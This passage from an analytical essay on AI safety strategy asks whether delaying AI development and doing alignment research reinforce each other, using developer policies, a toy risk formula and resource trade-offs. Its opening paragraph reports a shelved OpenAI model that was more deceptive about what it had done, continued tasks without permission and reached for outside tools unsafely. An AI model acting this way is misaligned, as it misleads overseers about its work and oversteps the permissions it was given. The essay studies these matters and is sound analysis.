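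The reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these faults in internal tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so the finding delayed a product but may not have delayed more capable models.

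Governments have done less. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the most promising laws passed or nearly passed so far mostly required companies to have a safety policy. None came close to requiring a pause under particular conditions. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Such rules could turn if-then commitments into law. So far, research findings have changed single companies' plans for weeks or for one product, but they have not produced a delay that lasts a year or binds competitors.

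### When evidence fails to bring delay

Researchers may be unable to show either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to be in it for a long time. More than nine months after introducing ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

Suppose a safety case must show that the risk is below 0.1%, but a government will act only on good evidence that it is above 5%. If the evidence is compatible with any risk from 0.05% to 8%, the developer can't justify continuing and the government won't order a halt. Karnofsky thinks a company that then stopped alone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would see its pause as an opportunity. More research could narrow the range, but that might take years.

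A commitment to pause can also distort the evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's old policy required it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. People generally understood the protections for the next levels to include securing the models against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in about two years without a pause, possibly of several years, or a comparable sacrifice. Finding that a model had reached one of those levels would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

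He led the rewrite of the policy, so he has an interest in defending it. But his account also reflects badly on the company's incentives, which makes it more credible. Under the new policy, the company's risk reports no longer trigger an automatic duty to stop, and he expects this to make honest reporting easier. The drawback is that no one is obliged to act on an alarming report. Outside evaluators could reduce the pressure on staff while preserving the duty to act, if they had enough access to reach their own conclusions.

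Anthropic also lost some trust because of the change. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment and had told him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a much earlier LessWrong post, had warned that the policy did not strictly require a pause. A test result is less likely to cause a delay if people doubt that the developer will keep its word.

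Reassuring results can weaken support for slowing down, even when they are only partly reliable. If 30 of every 100 new systems are dangerous, and a test catches half of the dangerous ones with no false alarms, then 15 systems fail and 85 pass. Of the 85 that pass, 15 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the estimated probability that a system is dangerous from 30% to about 18%.

| What the board would do without the test | Dangerous systems released without the test | Dangerous systems released with it |
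|---|---|---|
| Release, because it accepts any risk below 40% | 30 | 15 |
| Hold, because it accepts only risks below 20% | 0 | 15 |

The same test halves the number of dangerous releases by the reckless board but leads the cautious board to make 15 that it would not otherwise have made. The cautious board may still be right to use the test, since holding back 70 safe systems also has a downside. Research of this kind makes the reckless board delay more and the cautious board delay less, so whether evidence and delay are complements depends partly on how cautious the board already is.

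### What the time is for

Extra time lowers risk only if someone uses it well. In an appendix to his essay on restraint, Carlsmith considers several ways to use it. The main one is alignment research, by people or by AI systems. Another is to make some people more intelligent and let them solve the problem. Each use needs a different length of delay, and a slowdown would have to permit different activities for each.

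| Use of the time | How long it might take | What the slowdown must permit |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by people | Very long if the problem is hard, because researchers are scarce and slow | Experiments on AI systems |
| Alignment research by AI systems | Less, if the systems are safe and useful enough | Access to capable systems and the computing power to run them |
| Biological enhancement of human intelligence | Probably more than ten years, including the work of the enhanced people | Biological research, perhaps with AI help |
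| Emulation of human brains on computers | Long without AI help | AI labour for the research, and computing power for the emulations |
| Wider preparation for advanced AI | No fixed length | Work on institutions and on problems other than alignment |

Carlsmith favours alignment research by AI systems, partly because he doubts governments could sustain a halt for decades. A three-year delay would be too short for biological enhancement but might be long enough for a large AI workforce to make progress. He also mentions using the time to strengthen the slowdown, or to improve how people reason and coordinate before they decide whether to build superintelligence. He thinks deciding never to build it would be a serious mistake, and doubts restraint could be effective enough to allow it.

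Developers can do some of the preparation before any delay begins. *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises them to raise awareness of the danger, prepare to use AI systems for safety research, and improve security. Awareness makes a delay easier to obtain. Developers who are ready to use AI for research can spend the first month of a pause on experiments instead of setting up tools. Good security makes it harder for a rival to steal the model and end the delay early, and it lets researchers keep using a dangerous system under guard. A company that has done none of this could spend an entire three-month pause preparing.

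### The case for halting first

Some people think that extra time spent on today's alignment research would be wasted. Carlsmith describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI as believing that aligning superintelligence requires researchers smarter than today's geniuses. They would halt AI development, enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, so Yudkowsky may not reject all current work.

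Others fear that alignment research is too close to capability research. A better understanding of how models learn could help a developer make them more powerful. With 12 months left and no diminishing returns, a 10% increase in research effort would do more harm than good in this way only if it brought the dangerous system forward by more than about 33 days. If diminishing returns are as strong as λ = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 17 days. A project to find better tests for deception would probably bring the system forward by much less than that, but a project that made AI agents better researchers could easily exceed the threshold.

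This concern is a reason to halt before doing the riskiest research, because developers could not immediately use the findings during an effective halt. But the findings could still leak to a secret project, or add to an overhang that developers would exploit when the halt ended.

Carlsmith grants that a plain halt might be simpler to set up than a system that also approves new development, and that it could be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough. His main objection is that enhancing human intelligence would probably take too long, or would require alignment research on real AI systems anyway. Enhancement also might not remove the problem of motives. He thinks people are comfortable with human motives largely because society limits what any one person can do, not because people reliably turn down power. Much smarter people might escape those limits.

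This disagreement is about which kind of research complements a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares expect time to be valuable when combined with work on human intelligence, while Carlsmith expects it to be valuable when combined with work by AI systems. Both sides would consider a halt without useful work a poor substitute.

### A model of the interaction

A formula can show when extra effort makes extra time more valuable. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

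risk = R₀ × e^(−k × E × T)

R₀ is the risk without any research, E is research effort and T is time. The product of E and T is the earlier measure of progress without diminishing returns. The constant k sets how much each unit of progress lowers the risk, and it is higher for easier problems.

The next table starts from a risk of 40% and gives the reduction in risk from doubling the time from one unit to two.

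| Problem | Gain from doubling the time when E = 1 | Gain when E = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost hopeless (k = 0.01) | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Hard (k = 0.2) | 5.9 points | 8.8 points |
| Easy (k = 1) | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |

Delay and research are complements on the hard problem, where extra research effort makes the added time about 50% more valuable. They are substitutes on the easy problem, where extra effort halves the value of the added time because the researchers have already removed most of the risk. In that case, either delay or extra research may be enough on its own.

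More effort affects the value of time in two ways. Each month removes a larger share of the remaining risk, but less risk remains to remove. A small amount of extra time lowers the risk by k × E × risk per unit, and raising E changes that gain at the rate

k × risk × (1 − k × E × T)

Delay and research are complements while k × E × T is below 1 and substitutes once it is above 1. At exactly 1, the risk has fallen to 1/e of its starting level, or about 37%. A starting risk of 40%, for example, would have fallen to about 15%.

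If we take Greenblatt's 75% risk for a world with almost no effort as the starting point, delay and research stop being complements when risk falls to about 28%. His estimates lie on both sides of that threshold. In his safest scenario the risk is only 7%, so adding research would make further delay less valuable. In his worst scenario, each would make the other more valuable.

For the almost hopeless problem, delay and research are complements in the strictest sense, because doubling research effort doubles the value of extra time. But the gain is still less than one percentage point, so showing that delay and research are complements does not show that either is worth buying. People who think current methods cannot work put k near zero, so a larger research budget should not change their minds about a short delay.

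If k is uncertain and the three problems are equally likely, doubling the time lowers the risk by 5.2 points on average when E = 1 and by 4.8 points when E = 2. Delay and research are then slight substitutes on average, entirely because of the easy problem. They are still complements on the hard problem, where failing to act on both would do the most harm.

The 37% threshold depends on the formula. If 30% of the original risk would remain however much research was done, for instance because a careless rival might deploy first, delay and research would become substitutes sooner, when the risk had fallen to 56% of its starting level. Serial research, which extra staff cannot shorten, keeps them complements for longer.

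The formula also leaves out how research findings affect delay. If 10% more effort produces warnings that lengthen the available time by 2%, progress rises by 12.2%. If it produces reassuring results that shorten the time by 2%, progress rises by 7.8%.

### Why complements need not get equal shares

In the model, the scarcer lever is worth more per unit, whether time and effort are complements or substitutes. A small unit of time lowers the risk by k × E × risk and a small unit of effort lowers it by k × T × risk, a ratio of E/T. A funder therefore can't conclude that the next grant should be split evenly just because the two levers are complements.

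On the hard problem, with four units of research effort and one of time, the risk is 18.0%, and time and effort are still complements. Another tenth of a unit of time lowers the risk by 1.4 percentage points, while another tenth of a unit of effort lowers it by only 0.4. If both cost the same per unit, all of the next money should go to time. If time costs ten times as much per unit, all of it should go to effort. An even split would be worse in both cases.

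Diminishing returns to research effort would strengthen the case for buying time in this example, but the case would be weaker if the money bought only a small chance of delay.

When the alignment problem is hard, delay and research are complements because a successful campaign for delay makes every alignment project more valuable, including those whose researchers had no part in the campaign. This gives researchers a reason to welcome the campaign, but not to leave their own work and join it.

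### Rivals for people, money and trust

In practice, delay and research often draw on the same resources. In the formula, one changes while the other stays the same, but a developer with a fixed staff can't always change one without affecting the other.

People who can build a convincing test or assess a safety case would often otherwise do alignment research. If ten of a field's 100 researchers switched to work aimed only at getting a delay with 12 months left, they would have to gain about 40 days to make up for the lost research, assuming no diminishing returns, or about 20 days if λ = 0.5. They would need less delay if their tests also helped the remaining researchers find faults to fix.

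Karnofsky saw this competition inside Anthropic. Safety-minded staff often do much of the work that a company's safety policy creates, and he worries that this work diverts them from what should be their top priorities. He is unsure whether protecting the company's models against jailbreaks was worth the effort. He also thinks that focusing on a few prominent security measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, may have led it to neglect ordinary security improvements. A commitment can bring in more effort, as it did for the filters against dangerous requests, but it can also misdirect that effort.

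Delay and research compete for money in a company as well. OpenAI admits its stricter security standards brought great cost and delays to frontier research. A company that earns less because it postpones a model may have less to spend on alignment later. If it protects its alignment team from cuts, the team can work at full strength during the added time. If it cuts every team by a fifth, alignment researchers get no more done in 15 months than they would have in 12 without the delay, assuming no diminishing returns and cuts that last the whole period.

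Credibility is harder to replace than money. Karnofsky warns that expensive measures with little safety benefit can turn people against safety work in general, and can tempt staff to follow a rule's wording but not its purpose. An alarming result that later proves wrong could make officials ignore the next one. If researchers campaign for a slowdown, people may also read their results as advocacy. But if they stay silent about a danger they have found, they give up influence that might have gained them more time.

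Each camp can also weaken the other's case. Telling a government that alignment research is hopeless gives it a reason to halt development, but also to stop funding the research. A promise that AI systems will soon solve alignment makes the research look attractive, but it also makes a slowdown look unnecessary. Carlsmith tries to avoid both mistakes by supporting serious effort on research and restraint, and by asking advocates of restraint to stay open to evidence that the downsides of a particular slowdown have become too great.

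Shared institutions could reduce some of this competition. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for AI safety standards by early 2027. If it produced common tests and common conditions for resuming work, each company would need fewer of its own researchers to write them. A company that paused under a shared rule would also risk less of its credibility than one that paused on its own judgment. The companies would still have to agree on a standard strict enough to make them pause.
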